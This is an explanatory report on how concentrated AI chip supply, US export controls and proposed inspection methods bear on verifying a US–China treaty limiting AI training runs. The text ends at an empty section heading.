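# Chip supply leverage and mutual verification of AI compute

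## Who makes AI chips, and why that matters for a treaty

AI chips are processors built for training and running large AI models. To train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, a developer runs thousands or tens of thousands of these chips together in a data centre for weeks or months. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands control nearly every difficult step in making the best AI chips, and since 2022 the US government has used that position to keep many of them from China.

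Most proposals for an international agreement on AI start from chips. Under a typical proposal, the United States and China would limit how large a model anyone may train, and the limit would be checked by finding, counting and monitoring chips. Some proponents argue that this can work only while few firms make chips, so the two governments have to agree soon. Whether they are right depends on how the power to deny someone chips relates to the ability to find out how they use them.

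### The supply chain, from design to packaging

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. Stocks of different chips are usually counted in "H100-equivalents", after Nvidia's H100, so a chip with twice the H100's computing power counts as two. Nvidia's share depends on whether one counts revenue or units, and on what qualifies as an AI chip. The market research firm IDC puts it near 81 per cent for 2026, according to the market-data aggregator SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*, and other estimates run from roughly 70 to 86 per cent. The next largest designers, Google, Amazon and AMD, are also American. None of the four manufactures its own chips.

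Chip factories use light to print circuits onto silicon wafers, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. Developing them took several decades and billions of dollars, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). The paper adds that older machines might be able to produce high-end chips, but with a significant loss of efficiency. That is the route left to Chinese chipmakers while they cannot buy EUV machines.

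When people call the chip industry concentrated, they usually mean fabrication. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. A competitor could not catch up quickly even with unlimited money, because a new factory takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer. Customers have already booked TSMC's newest production process through 2028. TSMC now also makes chips in Arizona and plans five more factories there, so some production is leaving Taiwan but remains under the company's control.

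An AI chip also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this by stacking memory dies. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it. According to CNAS, the wider memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, but repeated overbuilding bankrupted most of them. HBM has also become the most expensive part of the chip. Its share of component costs grew from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI.

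In the last step, packaging, TSMC sets the processor and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin silicon layer that connects them, a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, reports that nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS and that no other firm offers an alternative at comparable scale or yield. TSMC roughly doubled its CoWoS capacity during 2025, to between 65,000 and 75,000 wafers a month, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses.

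Only one or a few firms can perform each of these steps, which makes them chokepoints, but some are more useful than others for counting AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big American designers took over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. Most of those wafers went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. A monitor could therefore count AI chips more accurately by tracking HBM and packaging, which are used almost entirely in AI chips, than by tracking TSMC's wafers.

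No single government controls the whole chip supply chain, either. The United States needs the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate, and its allies plan their industries around US rules that keep changing. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticizes the effect of these changes on the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan.

### Why proposed agreements count chips

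AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as hardware, and a treaty could in principle limit any of these. Sastry and colleagues compare these inputs and find that computing power, or "compute", is the easiest to govern, for reasons that nearly all later proposals repeat.

Large-scale compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, and its data centre needs permits, power lines and a lot of land. Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. Anyone can copy an algorithm once it is published, and Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

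Finally, compute is quantifiable. The amount of computation in a training run is, to a good approximation,

*C = N × p × u × t*

where *N* is the number of chips, *p* the peak speed of each, *u* the fraction of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and *t* the length of the run. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^24 operations. That is the limit in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of AI smarter than humans. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second in the arithmetic common in training. If developers achieve 40 per cent of that, 10,000 H100s reach the limit in about three days, and 16 of them need about five years. The draft would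 prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility, and the arithmetic shows why a number that small might be safe to ignore. A reliable count of a country's chips thus puts a ceiling on what the country could train in a given time.

Sastry and colleagues add a fourth property, the concentrated supply chain, which they think strengthens the other three. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists who advise the United Nations, gives much the same list but puts necessity first, meaning that frontier AI requires huge amounts of compute.

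Chatham House argues that better algorithms have made a policy built on hardware outdated, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a competitive model at far lower cost than its American rivals. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit would permit steadily more capable models. But chips have not become less important to frontier developers. CNAS reports that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, costs more now than it did several years ago, because demand has grown faster than efficiency. A limit on compute could still be useful, but it would need to be lowered regularly.

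An observer who finds a data centre still does not know which models are inside it, and this limit on detection matters more for a treaty. Sastry and colleagues write that identifying them would require the owner to monitor and report how the computers are used.

### Verification, denial and enforcement

The UN brief defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) gives a more useful definition for agreements between states: an agreement is verifiable to the extent that the states involved can determine whether the others are complying. Verification is mutual when each party can check the other's compliance.

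Denial is a supplier state's power to stop another state from getting a good, whether or not that state agrees. Enforcement is how the parties respond to a breach, from diplomatic protest and sanctions to stronger measures.

If Washington blocks a shipment of chips to a Chinese firm, the firm has fewer chips with which to exceed the limit of 10^24 operations. This is denial, and Washington learns nothing from it about how the firm uses the chips it already has. If inspectors enter the firm's data centre and establish that its chips are only answering users' queries with an existing model, that is verification. If they find a forbidden training run and the other parties impose sanctions, that is enforcement. Scher and colleagues separate the three in their draft. They use verification to catch secret violations by members, export controls mainly against states that stay outside the treaty,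 and sanctions or harsher measures to respond to violations that have been discovered.

In practice the terms overlap, because a supplier may want to check what happens to the goods it does sell. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming that an exported chip is still where it should be, that the buyer is legitimate, and that nobody is using the chip for a prohibited purpose. It suggests that the same methods could help monitor a future international agreement. The techniques may well carry over, but the relationship is different, because with exports only the seller checks the other party.

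Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), an engineering survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, observes that American export controls assume someone can confirm who uses a chip, and for what, after it is sold, but do not themselves provide a way to do so. For example, Washington now lets Chinese firms buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip, under licence, but the licence conditions are hard to audit or enforce once the chips are in China, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

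### The closing-window argument and an objection to it

The following argument that an agreement must come soon combines steps from different writers.

1. Frontier training takes so many AI chips that a state able to account for another's chips, and for their use, can verify a limit on training. Sastry and colleagues and the UN brief give the grounds for this.
2. Such an accounting is feasible because few firms make the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reckon that monitoring fewer than 20 factories would cover the supply.
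3. The concentration will not last. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, describes a supply chain that is gradually dividing into an American-led and a Chinese ecosystem, in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).
4. As production spreads and untracked chips accumulate, a full accounting becomes harder and at some point impossible. Scher and colleagues warn that both the spread of hardware and the loosening of supply bottlenecks grow more likely the longer an agreement waits.
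5. The tools for checking need a long lead time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop monitoring functions inside the chips, and four more years before enough of the world's chips have them.
6. So governments that want a verifiable agreement have only a limited period in which to get one, and it is already running out.

Ansari and the MIRI group draw different lessons from this. Ansari writes that the window of manufacturing concentration "is narrowing" and sees research as the urgent task, since five and a half to eight years of preparation might use up the whole window. Scher and colleagues want a treaty as early as possible, and would begin with inspectors who have physical access to the chips rather than wait for better hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten accept the second premise but not the urgency in the third, because they think the supply chain is unlikely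 to disperse in the coming years.

One objection accepts these facts about the supply chain but disputes that they make a treaty verifiable. Because the chokepoints lie in the United States and allied countries, those governments can keep chips from China without Beijing's agreement, but they cannot verify a treaty without it. To confirm that China is keeping to a limit on training, somebody has to learn where its chips are and what they are computing. Beijing would therefore have to declare its data centres, admit inspectors or accept monitoring equipment, and keep doing so after the first disagreement. China would also want to check American data centres, which would need Washington's consent. If neither government would have consented while TSMC made nine-tenths of the advanced chips, then verification was not possible even then, and the spread of chipmaking to China does not end an opportunity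 for it.

Several writers who rely on concentration come close to making this point themselves. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper by Scher and Thiergart says that inspectors could start counting chips in data centres almost at once with existing technology, but that they would need physical access, which requires a tighter and more detailed agreement among the participants. Koopmanschap and Barten state that they have not modelled how the United States and China would verify each other's domestic enforcement, and that sovereignty concerns may stop an agreement before any technical limit does. The UN brief's only claim about concentration is that a verification system would require "buy-in from a smaller number of players". Those players would still include both governments in a treaty between the United States and China.

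## How control of chip supply becomes the power to refuse

A chokepoint doesn't stop anyone from buying chips until a government turns it into rules that companies obey. That takes some legal work, because the goods are often not obviously American. American export law covers the sale of Nvidia's chips even if TSMC makes them in Taiwan, another Asian firm builds them into servers, and a data centre in Malaysia buys the servers without anything passing through the United States.

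### Jurisdiction, classification and licence

The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export regulations to an item from a foreign factory if the item is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if the factory relies on major equipment that is itself such a product. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American machines for steps such as etching, so TSMC's AI chips come under American law even though the company is Taiwanese. The version of the rule for AI chips applies to every destination, and the government kept that scope when it rewrote its chip controls in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip also stays under American jurisdiction when it becomes part of a foreign board or server, as an analysis in the National Law Review (2026) explains.

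US jurisdiction therefore rests on American tools and software rather than on TSMC's market share, and Washington does not formally need Taiwan's permission to use it. It may still seek allies' support first. In early December 2026, Congress was considering the Match Act, a bill on chipmaking machines. The bill would have US officials negotiate with key allies for a period and then impose the controls on foreign toolmakers anyway, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

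The next step is to define which chips count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, uses a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. It dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

*TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation*

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it performs half as many operations, but each counts double, so a designer can't lower a chip's TPP by quoting its speed in a different format. The strictest category, control number 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of the H100's. It also covers some slower chips with high enough performance for their area.

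An exporter has to apply to BIS for a licence to send such a chip to a restricted buyer. BIS presumes it will deny applications for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). However, it considers certain lower-performance chips for China case by case, which is how some Chinese firms could buy the H200. It presumes approval for the United Arab Emirates and two groups of less restricted countries. A Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a subsidiary abroad, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance summarized in Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*.

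### What the factories have to do, and what happens if they don't

All of this assumes that the chip is classified honestly, but a customer can lie to a factory about what a design is for. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore shifted the burden of proof in January 2025 with its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. A factory must now presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometre or newer process is a controlled AI chip, unless someone BIS accepts vouches for it.

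CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains how this works. The designer, the packaging company or in some cases the factory attests to the chip's performance. The test is based on the number of transistors, and the limit is roughly 30 to 40 billion, depending partly on whether the package contains high-bandwidth memory. Designers headquartered in China cannot get the status needed to vouch for their own chips. The factory must also fill in a customer-vetting form for each designer and report periodically to BIS. As a result, TSMC has become one of Washington's main sources of information about its own customers. A factory may have to turn away even a harmless chip if nobody reliable will attest to it.

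BIS tightened these duties in November 2026. Factories and packaging firms now need a licence to ship a controlled chip anywhere if BIS has neither approved nor authorized its designer. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that Israeli designers, among others, cannot qualify as "authorized", so those without full approval face immediate disruption.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation, and civil penalties of up to twice the value of the transaction. But American prosecutors may have trouble reaching a server dealer in Kuala Lumpur. For a foreign company, the worse threat is probably the Entity List, which names companies and people to whom nobody may ship specified American-controlled goods without a licence. TSMC could not run its newest factories for long without American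 machines, spare parts and software, and a cloud company without Nvidia's chips would have little to rent out. The government therefore enforces its export controls largely by threatening to cut violators off from American goods, which works only on companies that still want them.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until late 2026 the controls had a large gap. They covered the transfer of physical chips but not remote use, so a Chinese company could rent time on chips in another country. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of AI chips as a result, far out of proportion to their economies. BIS had once advised that selling computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user, as the law firm WilmerHale's *US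 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports.

An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the gap. The 132-page rule's stated purpose, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), is to ensure that companies from "countries of concern" cannot train advanced models on American chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, rather than the bureau itself. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed about issuing it.

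Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another embargoed country. At 15,800 TPP each, that is about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the usual rounded figure of 750.

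The threshold would be high for a treaty like the one MIRI has drafted, though WilmerHale calls it notably low. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 750 H100s would reach the draft's training limit of 10^24 operations in about 39 days. A Chinese company could therefore stay below the American threshold and still break such a treaty in less than six weeks. TPP measures how fast chips can compute, so a customer who rents 700 H100s for a week has the same TPP as one who rents them for a year.

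Because a provider might split one large cluster into several small ones, BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as a unified whole, even if their only connection is digital. It is less clear how to add up customers' access. WilmerHale describes BIS as counting the access that all the restricted companies receive, while the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to compare each customer group's share with the threshold. If ten unrelated Chinese customers each rent 500 H100s from one data centre, their combined access exceeds the threshold on WilmerHale's reading, but none of their individual shares does on Katten's.

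The requirement depends on what the exporter knows, so an exporter might prefer not to ask. BIS has tried to discourage this by expecting data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and exporters to obtain and keep records of those checks. If a data centre cannot or will not hand over the information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. The checks also have to go beyond the direct customer, because a Singaporean start-up that trains models for a Chinese company can trigger the requirement even if no Chinese company appears on the contract.

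The duty also continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre lawfully buys chips to serve local customers, then signs up a large Chinese customer two years later. BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its authorization, even if the current owner had nothing to do with the original import. The one notable exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. To use this exception, the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS.

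Chips shipped to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever their intended use, because BIS sees a raised risk that they will end up elsewhere. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. When it decides on applications, BIS considers how good the country's own export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement, which gives the five governments a reason to collect information that the US government wants. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in the same month that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, but it is unclear how much American pressure influenced this.

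Data centres already serving restricted companies on this scale have 90 days from the effective date, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. BIS also maintains that some of this business has been illegal since 2023, when it barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS reads that phrase as covering chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half the computing power. Many operators had assumed it did not, and BIS now invites those in violation to report themselves.

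The rule might not survive a challenge in court. BIS had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over cloud access, apparently because it thought it lacked that authority. Congress has not passed the bill. If a court decided that BIS does lack the authority, the older controls on shipping chips would presumably stand, but Chinese companies could go back to renting chips. The AI Overwatch Act, which congressional leaders agreed to attach to the annual defence legislation, also contains provisions on remote access and might settle the question.

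### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration declined to enforce. The Diffusion Rule would have divided the world into three tiers. Close allies would have had fairly free access to chips, embargoed countries almost none, and each country in the large middle tier a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A middle-tier country could have doubled its quota by making certain commitments to the US government, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, about 1,700 H100s, would not have counted towards the quota. The rule would also have controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

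The part most relevant to verification was a programme for data centres in the middle tier. Operators who wanted more chips than the quota allowed could apply for a special status that came with security requirements and American oversight. CSIS warned them to consider whether they were willing to disclose trade secrets to the US government in return. That programme ended with the rest, although BIS keeps an older, more general scheme for trusted buyers. The replacement focuses more on China, but it leaves much of the information-gathering to exporters and gives BIS less information directly from foreign data centres.

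### What the supplier learns

The US government needs information about buyers to decide whom to refuse, and the controls generate many records. The most precise are the monthly reports on shipments to American-owned buyers in the five countries. According to the analysis in the National Law Review, each report must state the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. A licence application provides similar details before the sale. Factories report to the government what they have learned about chip designers. Data centres mostly keep their customer files until BIS asks for them.

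A complete set of such records would be a good starting point for counting chips, but this set is incomplete. A European data centre with ordinary customers can still buy American chips without a licence, so no application describes what it buys. A sale record also goes out of date as soon as the buyer resells the chips. CSIS wrote that under the 2025 rules BIS seemed to rely on buyers to report their own holdings, and that exporters generally cannot see whether a customer passes chips on. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. Restricted chips were still reaching China in September 2026, according to the research group C4ADS (2026).

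### Checking where a chip is

The main proposal for filling that hole is to have the chip itself help prove its location. GPS will not do, since its signals are too weak inside a data centre and easy to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the alternative, which uses "landmark servers" at known places. The server sends the chip a signal, the chip answers with proof of its identity, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so

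*distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2*

where the division by two allows for the trip there and back. Suppose that an exporter sold the chip to a data centre in southern Malaysia and the landmark server is in Singapore. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, and really a good deal less, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, and an answer from there could not arrive in under 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can hold an answer back and make a chip seem farther away than it is. He cannot make it seem nearer, which is what he would need.

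The method can rule out that a chip is in China without giving its exact address. Its weak point is that the server has to be sure which chip answered. The chip identifies itself with a secret key stored inside it, which someone with physical access may be able to extract. A device in Malaysia could then use the key to answer in the chip's place while the chip runs in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, suggest recognizing each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. They re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips this way, but only in small-scale tests.

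*Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is probably the most thorough assessment. It compares methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they are, and concludes that signal checks, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible combination. CSET expects this combination to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. But it also finds significant shortcomings that it thinks have had too little attention. For instance, somebody has to know where each chip should be, even after it has changed hands several times, and CSET recommends giving that job to a single body. Inspections also face the old problem of access, because a chip that stops responding may be broken, disconnected or in China, and an inspector has to enter the building where it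 is supposed to be to find out which.

The Chip Security Act would make some such mechanism compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill with minimal changes. Eastland reported that this greatly increased its chances of becoming law, but Congress had not yet passed the defence bill. The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) notes that signal checks are only one of several options and that "periodic on-site audits" would also suffice. She warns that owners could move chips before an expected visit, and argues that inspections should be random or come at very short notice.

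The duty applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so chips already installed abroad would seem to escape it until they next change hands. The Act also would not give Washington a way to switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong place. *The Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund page supporting the bill, quotes a clause under which the bill does not require kill switches or geofencing. Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But in the week the bill advanced, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run Nvidia's location software, so some tracking may start without a law.

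### What export controls leave unknown

None of these channels would show what a chip is computing. Of the four quantities that set the size of a training run, sales records give the number of chips and their peak speed, and location checks help to confirm that the number is still right. The other two, efficiency and running time, can be found only inside the data centre, as can whether the chips are training a model at all. Customer files could provide a little more information, since Katten advises data centres to obtain statements about intended use, including model training. But such a statement is only the customer's promise, since nobody has observed the work. Supporters of location checks present this limit as an advantage, because the checks do not expose the data that the chips process.

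BIS also gets no filings on chips made outside the controlled supply chain. When a Chinese company designs an AI chip and a Chinese factory makes it, nobody has to send BIS a licence application, an attestation or a monthly report, even if American law claims to cover the tools in the factory. Refusing sales widens this gap. A Malaysian data centre opens its customer files because it hopes to buy more chips, but a Chinese company that expects BIS to turn it down has no such reason. The stricter the denial, the less Washington learns from the buyer it most wants to know about. The export controls do not oblige anyone in China to declare anything, though Washington may still learn something from intelligence or smuggling investigations.

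Beijing receives none of this information. Licence files and monthly reports go to BIS, customer records go to exporters, and the answers to location checks would go to Nvidia, BIS or a contractor that BIS certifies. Most of it would be of little use to Beijing, because the controls concern chips that leave American possession or serve foreign customers. An American developer that trains a model in Texas exports nothing and files no export report. China cannot set up an equivalent system, since American developers do not depend on Chinese factories for their AI chips.

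## What mutual verification requires of the state being checked

A treaty between the United States and China would have to establish how many AI chips each country has, including those it made itself, and what it has used them for. Export controls don't provide this information. The ban on training runs above 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft treaty illustrates how much of this depends on the inspected state's permission. The example here is American inspectors checking whether China is complying with the ban, but Chinese inspectors would need the same access in the United States.

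*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into four claims. China first declares its data centres and how they have been used. Inspectors must then confirm that the declarations are true, that the declared work obeys the rule, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that China has no large stock of chips elsewhere. If all four claims hold, nobody in China can have carried out a large forbidden run. A government that wants to cheat will target the claim that is hardest to check, so the system is about as reliable as the check on that claim.

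### Declaring data centres and chips

China would first have to say where its large data centres are, who owns them and how many AI chips each one holds. Both China and the United States would need rules that oblige companies to report this. Owners would also declare what the chips did, reporting the model's weights, the training data, the code and some intermediate results for each large job.

Declaring the list of sites is less sensitive than declaring the records of use, according to Baker and colleagues. An enemy could use the list to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted that risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. The records of use contain AI companies' most valuable secrets, so they would have to go into equipment that lets an inspector test them without reading them.

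An agreement also has to set how small a data centre must be before its owner can leave it off the list. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart, warns that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. The problem is worse under a limit of 10^24 operations, which 5,000 H100s would reach on their own in about six days. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, in one case exchanging updates only every 38 minutes. A treaty that covered only the largest data centres would rest on the assumption that such methods cannot keep up with the frontier, which is unclear.

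A rival could still learn a good deal about the biggest sites without China's permission. Satellites can photograph construction and detect waste heat, and analysts can use estimated power consumption to make a rough estimate of computing power. Concentrated supply also helps, because exporters' sales records provide a second count of China's chip imports. According to the MIRI report, export controls also reduce the number of governments that have to take part, though China would have to declare just as much.

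### Confirming the declaration on site

The simplest method in the MIRI report is to send inspectors to count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, while most of the report's other methods need years of research. But it also depends most clearly on the host state's cooperation, because the state must let the inspectors in. Ansari's survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It classes six of them as means of verification and, of those, rates only physical inspection as deployable today.

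Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose an operator has secretly moved 2,000 of a data centre's 100,000 declared chips. Inspectors who check 150 chips at random have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If the operator had moved only 1,000, they would have to check about 300 for the same chance. This works only if the inspectors choose the chips themselves and the operator does not know the choice in advance. Each chip also needs an identity that is hard to copy, or the operator could bring in substitutes for the inspection.

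The visits would have to be frequent or the cameras reliable, because the 2,000 missing chips could perform 10^24 operations in about two weeks and be back in their racks before the next inspection. Baker and colleagues would therefore use tamper-evident cameras and track random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. A data centre could also have hidden rooms, so they borrow a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors compare a nuclear plant with its declared design, sometimes during construction, to rule out hidden rooms and pipes.

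The host can make inspections somewhat less alarming by having its own staff accompany the inspectors throughout, as host governments have done for decades in nuclear arms control. Checking chips' locations by measuring signal delay might replace some visits, though China would have to let its chips respond to the signals. A rival outside a data center has almost no way to determine how many chips it holds, because a half-empty hall and a full one running at half power may use similar amounts of electricity. A manufacturer's records would help inspectors recognize the chips once they were inside, but TSMC has no records for chips that a Chinese factory has made.

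### Working out what the chips computed

A correct count tells inspectors what a data centre could have done. To find out what it did, they can use compute accounting, which treats computing power a little like money in an audit. The operator lists its jobs, the inspectors confirm how much computation each one took, and they subtract the total from what the chips could have performed. The data centre passes if

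*N × p × u × t − D < L*

where the first term is the total computation from the formula for training runs, *D* is the confirmed work and *L* is the treaty's limit.

The limit of 10^24 operations makes this very demanding. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of that, the remaining 1 per cent is enough for a dozen forbidden runs. With a limit of 10^26 operations, a single run would take up 8 per cent of the year's computation, so an error of 1 per cent would matter much less. Baker and colleagues design their methods for activities that use thousands of chips over several months, but 5,000 H100s running for three months perform about 16 times as many operations as MIRI's draft permits. A lower limit therefore requires more precise measurement and probably more intrusive inspection.

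The hardest quantity to establish is *u*, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the job and how well the engineers have programmed it. An operator who reports 30 per cent when the chips achieve 40 per cent can hide a quarter of the work. Inspectors might notice that the declared jobs ran oddly slowly, or that the chips drew more power than those jobs needed, but only with measurements from inside the building.

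Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims without the others. One layer relies on security features in the AI chips. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved basic software, and that software can sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. The chip also keeps a secure count of its certificates, so the operator cannot delete one unnoticed. This layer gives the most direct evidence of the six, but that evidence is only as reliable as the chip's security. A graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Flaws in finished hardware usually cannot be repaired, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

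Another layer taps the connections between chips without modifying the chips themselves. The inspectors' devices record some of the passing data and compare it with what the declared job should have sent. A tap between individual chips would have to handle terabytes per second on proprietary links, which would need to be redesigned. Connections between servers are slower and easier to modify, but a tap there misses whatever happens inside each server. Even these connections would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the device could keep only random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from such samples that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

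Inspectors could also attach sensors for power, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and have a trusted computer repeat parts of the declared work. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, repeats the training between them and sees whether the result is approximately the same. A dishonest developer might combine segments from different training runs, so that only the joins are false and a random check would probably miss them. Baker and colleagues would therefore run tests that need little computation on every segment, and require the initial weights and the order of the training data to be verifiably random, which makes a training record much harder to forge. Researchers have so far tested these defences only in limited experiments.

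The remaining three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a frontier project has many potential witnesses. Whistleblowing and interviews need hardly any new technology, but the inspected government would have to let its engineers meet foreign inspectors regularly in person and refrain from punishing them. To avoid exposure, it could also give the forbidden work to a small, closely watched team, which becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

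Of the six layers, national intelligence is the only one that Baker and colleagues say may work without the inspected state's cooperation. They call the layers "largely independent", which seems right for technical failures, since a flaw in a chip's secure boot would not affect a power sensor or a whistleblower. But the other five layers all depend on the government's consent. If Beijing or Washington withdrew it, the chips might keep signing certificates, but nobody outside would receive them, and the sensors and interviews would stop at about the same time.

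### Checks that reveal less

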